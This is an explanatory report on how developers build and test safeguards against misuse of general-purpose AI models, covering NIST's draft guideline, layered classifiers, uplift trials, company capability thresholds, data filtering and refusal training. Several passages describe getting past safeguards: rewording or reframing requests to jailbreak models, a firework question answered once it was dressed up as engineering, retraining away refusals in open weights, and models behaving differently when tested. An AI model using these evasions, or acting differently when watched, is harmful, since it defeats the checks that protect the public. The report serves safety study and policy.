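# Safeguards against malicious use of general-purpose AI models: how they are built, tested and maintained

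## What misuse safeguards do, and the order of the work

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that keeps users of an AI model from getting harmful help from it. This report covers safeguards for general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and which can perform many tasks in many products, from chat assistants to coding tools. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses such a model to cause harm. It does not include accidents or actions a model takes on its own. US agencies distinguish misuse from a model's own actions by who gave the instruction. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published practices for handling AI agents that take "uninstructed" actions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action counts as instructed if text planted by an attacker caused it.

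NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, gives three examples of misuse: building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, and making sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. Fraud also belongs on this list. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count scams, fraud and blackmail among the harms that people already commit with AI-generated content, though they found little systematic data on how often this happens. The evidence on cyberattacks comes largely from AI companies, whose security analyses describe criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help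 to novices, but failing to rule out such help does not show that the models would provide it. Those tests try to measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a harm, compared with the tools that person already has.

NIST notes that people sometimes call these models "dual-use" because they can do both good and harm. In biology, for example, a vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus enters a cell, how it evades the immune system and how to grow it in a laboratory. Someone who wants to spread disease needs much of the same knowledge, and a question alone rarely shows which of them is asking. Similarly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, point out that strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users and also useful for breaking into computers, so a developer who trains it away removes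 much of the product's value.

Every safeguard can therefore fail by missing misuse or by blocking legitimate requests, which is called overblocking. A developer could stop all biological misuse by refusing every question about biology, or end overblocking by refusing nothing, so a claim that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests means little unless the developer also reports the share of harmless requests it stops. How much harm overblocking does depends on the type of misuse. Nobody has a legitimate need for a sexual image of a child, so refusing every request for one blocks no legitimate use. The requests wrongly blocked are related ones, such as those from a paediatrician or a child-protection worker.

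### One request on its way through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer can therefore place checks before the model, in it and after it. Suppose a user wants help making a large quantity of a toxic chemical and disguises the request as a question about pesticide manufacture.

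The account check comes first, when the developer knows how the account pays, which organisation is behind it and whether earlier requests led to a warning, but not yet what the user wants. NIST suggests reserving the riskiest features for users with a lower risk of misuse and for settings that are easier to monitor, so a verified chemical firm might get an answer that an anonymous account would not.

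Next, an input classifier scores the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model or probe that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. The input classifier receives the text of the request, and the earlier conversation if the developer passes that along, but there is no answer yet to check. The pesticide story helps the attacker most at this stage because the classifier has little else to judge.

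If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which may refuse it because of refusal training. The main model generally handles chemistry better than a small classifier and can take the whole conversation into account. But it is also the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. An input that gets it to give help its safeguards should have blocked is called a jailbreak. At this stage, the developer can also monitor the model's internal computations along with its inputs and outputs, as Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 update.

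An output classifier then checks the answer before the user sees it or while it is being displayed. The cover story helps the attacker less at this stage, because any production steps for a toxic agent are in the answer whatever the question claimed to be about. But a single answer doesn't show where the information will go, or whether the user collected the remaining pieces in other conversations that each looked harmless.

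Only later review, in which staff and automated tools look across days and accounts, can bring those conversations together. NIST recommends starting with a lightweight automated scan and having people inspect what it flags, which lets limited staff cover more and keeps most conversations private. By the time of the review the user already has the answer, but the developer can still close the account, work out which check failed and repair it.

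Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering holes in the others. How much the stack helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose the input classifier, the model's refusal and the output classifier each let through one harmful request in ten. One request in a thousand passes all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if the same disguises work against all of them. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between. A developer finds out where by attacking the whole stack, since multiplying the error rates of single layers assumes that they fail independently.

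This arrangement assumes that the developer hosts the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download, run and retrain it. Of the five checks, only the model's own refusal remains in such an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove that refusal by retraining.

### Before development, during it and in deployment

Safeguards are one kind of mitigation, a term that covers any measure that lowers misuse risk, including limits on access and a delayed release. NIST's draft AI 800-1 sets out seven objectives for managing misuse risk. It ties four of them to particular stages in a model's life and notes that the other three (planning, protection and disclosure) may apply at every stage.

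| Objective in NIST AI 800-1 | Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before development | Forecasts the model's abilities, writes threat profiles, estimates likelihood and harm |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | All stages | Matches expected abilities to mitigations, sets aside time and staff |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | All stages | Guards the weights against thieves and insiders |
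| 4. Measure misuse risk | Development | Tests dangerous abilities, has a red team attack the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Development, up to release | Installs safeguards, judges the remaining risk, then releases, restricts or delays |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Deployment | Watches use, handles incidents, takes reports from outsiders |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | All stages | Publishes methods and results, reports incidents |

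The order matters because each step supplies what the next one needs. A threat profile is a written account of who might misuse the model, for which tasks, how, and with what harm. Without one, a developer does not know which abilities to test. The model does not yet exist when the profile is written, so the NIST draft has developers forecast from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. Developers look at how often people misuse these models, how useful the models are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards hold. Where the forecast is uncertain, the draft advises testing more often during training and planning for more mitigation than the forecast calls for.

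A developer can also plan its response in advance by naming a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing the tests and mitigations they intended to apply as their models grew more capable, according to Bengio and colleagues.

NIST suggests testing the same model during development without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. For the test without safeguards, developers often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to measure what help it could give an attacker. Then a red team, people or programs assigned to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the same help from the safeguarded version. The difference between the two results measures how much protection the safeguards provide. If the developer adds safeguards in response, NIST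 suggests red-teaming the model again. If the risk still cannot be managed, the developer has to decide whether to change the release or delay it.

Protection against theft is among the objectives because a thief who copies the weights can use the model without the account checks, the classifiers and the later review. NIST distinguishes this "unauthorized access" from unauthorized use, where someone with a legitimate account jailbreaks the model or breaks its terms of service. Some of the draft's firmest advice is that a developer should build a model that depends on secrecy only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

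AI 800-1 is voluntary and still a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST issued the first version in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. No final version seems to have followed, and the document appears to have stalled, though NIST may yet finish it. In mid-November 2026, NIST's list of AI news included two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, and the October practices on uninstructed agents, but no finished AI 800-1. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a government policy tracker entry, lists its status from 15 March 2025 onward as "processing consultation". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a July research paper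 on weapons uplift, still cites the second draft.

The institute behind the draft has since changed its name and some of its work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST may return to misuse in its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise that guide, possibly with a part on misuse and malfunction.

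### Marginal risk and residual risk

The draft uses two measures of risk throughout. Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that exists without it. The baseline includes search engines, textbooks and other AI models. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place, and a developer judges it by looking at the model as it will be released, with its safeguards and access rules.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud, and each success does the same damage. Twenty succeed with the tools they already have, 100 would succeed with an unguarded model, and 35 would succeed with the guarded model. The unguarded model's marginal risk is therefore 80 extra frauds. The safeguards remove 65 of those, and 15 remain. Since NIST applies its guideline only to the risk that a model adds, the residual risk a developer has to justify is those 15 frauds, not the 20 that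 would have happened anyway.

Measuring only the risk a model adds to what already exists keeps developers from spending effort on alarming answers that are available in any library. But NIST counts existing models as part of the baseline, so a developer whose rivals have already released something nearly as dangerous can truthfully report a small increase in risk, even though a series of such increases may add up to a large one.

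Neither measure is as precise as it is in the example. The draft therefore suggests a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real one, which should be wider where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. The margin also has to allow for later changes in risk, because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model and get around its safeguards after testing ends.

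### Why the work is hard

NIST calls the whole approach "nascent", partly because a model is only one of the things an attacker needs to cause harm. A person who wants to release a toxic agent has to choose it, obtain materials, produce it, keep it stable and spread it, and a model may help with only some of these tasks. A high score on a chemistry test is therefore not enough to measure risk. Controls on materials may do more to prevent the harm than anything a developer can install. A safeguard does the most good at a task where the attacker has no other source of help, and very little at a task that a textbook already covers. The argument is weaker for abusive images, where the model's output is itself the harm and almost no other steps are needed.

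Attackers are also hard to imitate. A developer may lack the time, equipment or specialist knowledge that a determined group could bring, and information about weapons is often closely guarded. A fully realistic test is often out of the question because it would mean making the dangerous substance or the abusive image. Testers therefore use substitute tasks, but NIST warns that performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another, even when the two look related. Substitute tasks can understate the danger or overstate it. For example, a cheap early test may suggest a danger that a more realistic one does not confirm.

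Safeguards are also brittle. According to the draft, models trained to decline a harmful request will often comply when an adversary rewords it or adds text around it. Bengio and colleagues say this is because developers find it difficult to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it reliably in every situation it will meet. They also cite figures that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, in which attackers who used specially designed inputs and had ten tries succeeded about half the time. The rate had been falling slightly.

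The last difficulty is that methods for testing safeguards are still at an early stage. NIST wrote in January 2025 that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards would be adequate under real conditions, and official guidance has been slow to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices in AI evaluation generally are only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming. NIST (2026) also found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring systems after release. According to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 report, testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous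 ability can go undetected until after the model is released to the public.

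## Deciding which misuse to guard against and how strong safeguards must be

Developers cannot guard equally well against every possible misuse of a general-purpose model, so they start by forecasting what the planned model will be able to do. NIST advises them to rely mainly on evidence from models that are widely used and well studied. Evidence from weaker models is also useful, because if people can already misuse one for some purpose, a stronger model will probably serve that purpose better. Developers can also let outside experts experiment with partly trained versions, since they may find uses that the staff missed. Later, developers should compare the forecast with what people actually did, to learn how accurate their forecasts are.

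Companies seem to be worst at looking for risks they did not expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more than it has promised.

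### Writing a threat profile

For each worrying ability, the developer writes a threat profile that breaks a potential attack into a chain of tasks and marks those the model would help with. One ability may need several profiles. For example, NIST points out that a criminal organisation and a government might use automated discovery of software vulnerabilities in different ways.

The description of the attacker matters most in practice, because it determines who should take part in later tests, how long they get and what equipment they may use. Many companies leave it vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 companies' frameworks. The AI developer Magic was unusually exact, describing a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science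 undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million worth of computing. Other companies wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Records of past attacks can supply realistic values. In one analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000. At the other extreme, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on making sarin. The attackers in these records had no AI models, however, and a model might change which kinds of attacker succeed.

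Technical staff may know little about how criminals behave or how abusive images spread, so the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, urged NIST to recommend independent experts for this step, including social scientists. A good profile can also help a developer choose between safeguards. Google DeepMind, in a passage that Zhang quotes, reasons that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model's weights, though a cybercrime syndicate might. If so, developers have less reason to worry about these people stealing the weights than about what they can get through an ordinary account.

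### A small group planning a network intrusion

One of Zhang's worked profiles describes five criminals who want money quickly. They rent their servers and buy ready-made attack tools. They are fairly competent with AI systems, have moderate funds and plan to finish within days, but they know little about any particular target. A model would probably help them most by providing information about their targets.

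Suppose their plan has four tasks: research a victim, get into its network, spread far enough to do damage, and collect a ransom. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance of completing a task once the earlier ones are done.

| Task | Existing tools | Unguarded model | Model with safeguards on the entry task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research a victim | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Get into the network | 20% | 40% | 20% |
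| Spread through it | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Collect the ransom | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 4% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

The unguarded model roughly triples the chance that any one attack succeeds. It may also save the group enough time to attack 30 victims a month instead of ten. If so, the two effects together would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.4 a month to about 3.8. NIST asks developers to consider such increases in scale as well as gains in skill. Developers also have to estimate how many such groups exist, how much damage each attack does, and how well the victims can defend themselves.

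The table also suggests that safeguards should focus on the entry task, since blocking help with it halves the success rate. Blocking research on companies would achieve less and would inconvenience many salespeople and journalists. The model gives no help with collecting the ransom, so banks and police can do more to stop that step than the developer can.

The developer uses the profile to decide what it will do at each level of the model's ability. If the model only speeds up research, account rules and later review may be enough. If it can help people with little skill break into a network, the developer might require refusal training and classifiers that have held up under red-team testing. If it can carry out an entire attack alone against a well-defended network, the developer might limit access to vetted defenders or postpone the release. NIST recommends writing down why the planned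 safeguards should be adequate and what will happen if tests show they are not.

Anthropic calls such rules if-then commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about its own framework. Setting the rule early makes it harder for a developer to lower the standard once a model is ready to sell.

### Measuring what the model can do

Once a version of the model exists, the developer can test it to check the forecast of its capabilities. The tests should use a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what the model can do. NIST suggests starting with quick automated tests, then running slower, more precise ones if the results look dangerous or are inconclusive.

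Many of the automated tests are sets of questions. Zhang describes LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and the VCT, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. A low score is fairly reassuring if the testers tried hard to get good answers, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to guide someone through the work. But leading models no longer get low scores. When OpenAI compared models on practical biology knowledge in August 2025, the best came within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts. Developers therefore can't clear a leading model with these tests and must go on to the next stage.

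In expert probing, specialists question the model at length. They test how well it plans experiments or separates good ideas from poor ones, and judge whether it would be useful to someone making a weapon. Anthropic's experts judged that Claude Opus 4.6 speeds up research but doesn't produce truly new insights. Such verdicts depend on which experts take part and what resources they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports of expert probing rarely include a measure of what a motivated person could do with a search engine, so they can't show how much the model adds.

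A controlled trial can make that comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model alone. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answers. The researchers then divide the score of people with the model by the score of people with ordinary tools, so a result of 1 means no uplift and 5 means people scored five times as high with the model.

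This ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of four, though the second means far more additional people can do the task. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial, the sample may just have missed the few people who could have succeeded unaided.

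Small samples also cause a more common error. Researchers will often find "no significant difference" even when the model helps, and readers may take this as evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues found inconsistent methods, missing comparison groups and samples too small in existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They want trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. A claim of safety should rest on an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude any effect above a limit the researchers chose beforehand.

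All these methods understate the danger if testers get less out of the model than an attacker would. NIST recommends improving the prompts, connecting the model to software tools and retraining it for the task, then allowing for any remaining gap between the testers' resources and the attacker's. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. According to Zhang, the UK AI Security Institute found that models completed more cyber tasks when testers paid for them to process more text, so tests on a tight budget had underestimated what a better-funded attacker could do.

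### Two trials with novices

Two studies from early 2026 seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. In March, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley reported a trial on biosecurity knowledge tasks. According to Zhang, novices who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search.

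The difference in tasks probably explains most of this. A language model can do much of a knowledge task itself, and a novice can score well by copying a good answer. In a laboratory, the novice also has to handle the materials, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it. Someone who plans a biological attack needs both knowledge and practical skill, so neither trial can replace the other.

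The laboratory result is also less precise than it looks. The trial split 153 people about evenly, and the percentages correspond to roughly four successes in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval for the uplift ratio of about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of an effect worth detecting. But it is poor evidence against a doubling, which would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands.

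Neither result is strong evidence about the models that people use now. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the knowledge trial included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which date from the same period. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published. Because these trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on cheap tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. That might work for knowledge tasks, but for laboratory work, researchers would first need enough trials to learn how test scores relate to practical success, and they have almost none.

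### The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers could set a limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, and compare each model with it. In comments on the first NIST draft, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that this comparison should not determine whether a developer releases a model. They wanted NIST to include capability thresholds too. These are easier to apply because developers can test whether a model completes a task but have little data on how many people would attempt a biological attack.

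Setting a capability threshold still requires a judgement about risk, because someone has to decide that a model at that level is acceptable with certain safeguards. Companies rarely explain that decision. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The main thresholds for misuse concern chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A threshold would add little for fraud or sexual images because models in use can already help with both. For these, the developer mainly has to decide how many legitimate requests it is willing to block by mistake.

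| Developer | Thresholds | Safeguards attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2: able to replace world-leading specialists in developing new ones | Access controls, real-time classifiers, later monitoring and rapid repair of jailbreaks, a package it calls ASL-3. It also publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports |
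| OpenAI | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented ones | At High, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. At Critical, during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels for the most serious threats, with Tracked Capability Levels added in some domains | Mitigations begin before a model reaches a critical level. Staff then decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable |

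The wording for CB-1 comes from hugobowne's notes, *CB Threat Models*. According to the notes, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) described its approach in September 2025 and added the tracked levels in April 2026.

Anthropic has rewritten its upper threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. By February 2026, Zhang reports, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 gave such help. In April the policy referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the May version, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents. Anthropic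 calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold as updated. The new wording looks harder to meet, since a model might save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not at CB-2, the upper threshold.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this upper level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted access to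 networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the weights and paused work that did not meet the new rules. In September the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, became the first that OpenAI classified as Critical.

OpenAI had set this threshold long before, but it seems to have worked out much of its response while Astra was in development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had warned that OpenAI had not yet decided what it would do about Critical abilities. It also complained that the framework contained little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

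How a developer handles doubt can matter as much as how it words a threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold will act later, and tests of the most dangerous abilities rarely give proof either way. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out such abilities might soon be difficult or impossible.

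These classifications may change quickly. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The criticism mentioned in the summary concerns AI that can build itself, so the activation may be unrelated to misuse.

### The dispute over marginal risk

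Developers and their critics disagree about whether a rival's release of a dangerous model justifies relaxing safety requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. OpenAI had adopted a related clause in April 2025, under which it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

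The argument for such clauses is that safeguards have drawbacks and should provide some protection in return. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it prevents no attack, and vaccine researchers or network defenders lose a useful tool. A careful company that stops on its own may also leave AI development to careless ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic argued that, given the competition, sticking blindly to its old principle would not make the world safer.

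Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make trust between companies and governments harder to build. Stelling and colleagues worry that standards could fall across the industry because several companies measure their risk against competitors. For example, if each of ten successive releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

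Whether an alternative model belongs in the baseline depends largely on whether it would remain available whatever the developer does. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it belongs there. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a rival's hosted model, because the rival could still add safeguards or withdraw it, and may be watching what others do. If each company assumes the other's model won't change, both can end up with weaker safeguards than either would have chosen alone.

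Developers can avoid part of the problem by reporting two figures, the risk compared with today's alternatives and the risk compared with that at a fixed date before such models existed. The first helps developers decide whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile, and the second would reveal a slow rise in risk across the industry. Anthropic's new risk reports go some way towards such reporting. As thezvi describes them, they should disclose cases where a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to what rivals already offer.

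The baseline also has to match what the attacker in the threat profile can obtain. The five criminals in the intrusion example could not switch to a rival's model if its classifiers also blocked them. A developer that treats the rival's model as if it had no safeguards will underestimate how much its own release adds to the baseline.

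## Limits trained into the model

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Shorter training afterwards turns it into an assistant and shapes how it answers. To limit the harmful help a model gives, a developer can keep hazardous text out of pretraining, train the model to decline certain requests, or try to remove knowledge it already has, which researchers call unlearning. These limits stay in the model when someone downloads it, so they matter most for open-weight models, though retraining can undo them.

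### Filtering the training data

A pretraining dataset can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and checking them all with a large model would take a lot of computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that first searches each document for technical terms. A language model compiled the list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then check the rest and remove only those it scored as hazardous. The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

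For most of the training text, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. In the last part of training, which used more specialised text, the list removed 9.4% of documents on its own and 5% when combined with the classifier. The filtering also removed plenty of harmless text. Even with the classifier, it discarded an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The researchers accepted such errors because they were more worried about missing hazardous documents.

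They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. On one test of weapons-related biology that prevented models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable general knowledge. But all the models were weak even for their size, because the researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered version could answer half the questions on a four-choice biology test. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about leading models.

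Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering the training data reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model's margin above guessing fell by a third. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the result shows that the filter worked but not how much it would remove from a stronger model. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly, but chemistry and biology were the subjects most at risk when the filter was too strict.

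Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on tests and still filter poorly. A large model instructed to look for weapons content scored highest of the classifiers on artificial test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer can only be sure that a filter works by training a model on the filtered text and testing it, which is expensive.

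Both of these filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a page. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering, with less damage to biology. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

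Filtering makes most sense for specialised knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data. It is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. It also seems to work badly against offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost any text. A developer must choose the filter before pretraining, so fixing a serious mistake may mean retraining the model.

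A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and tested the models with and without a paper's abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the web. The researchers argue that a person with a search tool could find the text without the model. That is true of simple facts, but a novice may still need the model to explain a paper or apply it to a practical problem.

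### Known images of child abuse

Child-protection organisations compile lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that specialists have confirmed as child sexual abuse material. Developers of models that produce images can compute a hash for each training image and remove any image whose hash matches one on the lists. Some kinds of hash still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the image. Staff do not have to look at the images, and the model loses nothing of legitimate value, so developers that train on images have little reason to skip this step.

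The lists contain only images that someone has found and confirmed. Classifiers can look for new ones, but they make more errors. A model might also learn to produce abusive images by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping sexual images out of the training data, though this makes the model somewhat less useful to artists and medical users. These measures do not prevent someone from retraining an open-weight model on abuse images. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

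### Refusal training and written rules

Refusal training usually begins with examples of requests and good answers, some of which are refusals. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The scores originally came from people, whose ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Developers have since written down more of what they want. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles. For its rule-based rewards, OpenAI splits a policy into clauses and uses them to score an answer in more detail.

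OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its o1 and o3 models. It gives a model a request along with the written policy on that topic, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains on the request and the recorded reasoning but leaves out the policy, so that the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

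Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked, but outsiders keep finding new ones, partly because refusal training teaches a model to judge the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two questions that asked for the same information about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model refused the one that sounded more suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

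Refusal training costs far less than pretraining a model again and leaves the model's knowledge intact for legitimate users. The developer can also revise it when its policy changes. These advantages make it a sensible default for hosted models, where other safeguards can catch some of its failures. Its main drawback is that the model also refuses some legitimate requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal behavior with a few hundred steps of further training.

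Models trained on filtered data still need refusal training, since a model that lacks knowledge may give a confident, wrong answer. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token filtering made refusal training easier. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

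### Safe partial answers

A model often doesn't need to refuse a request outright, because the danger comes from specific details in the answer. For example, it can explain how car thieves usually work without giving instructions for stealing a particular car. In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completions, a form of training based on the safety of the model's answer instead of the request, and first used it in GPT-5. The model can answer fully, give general information without operational details, or decline and suggest something safer. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

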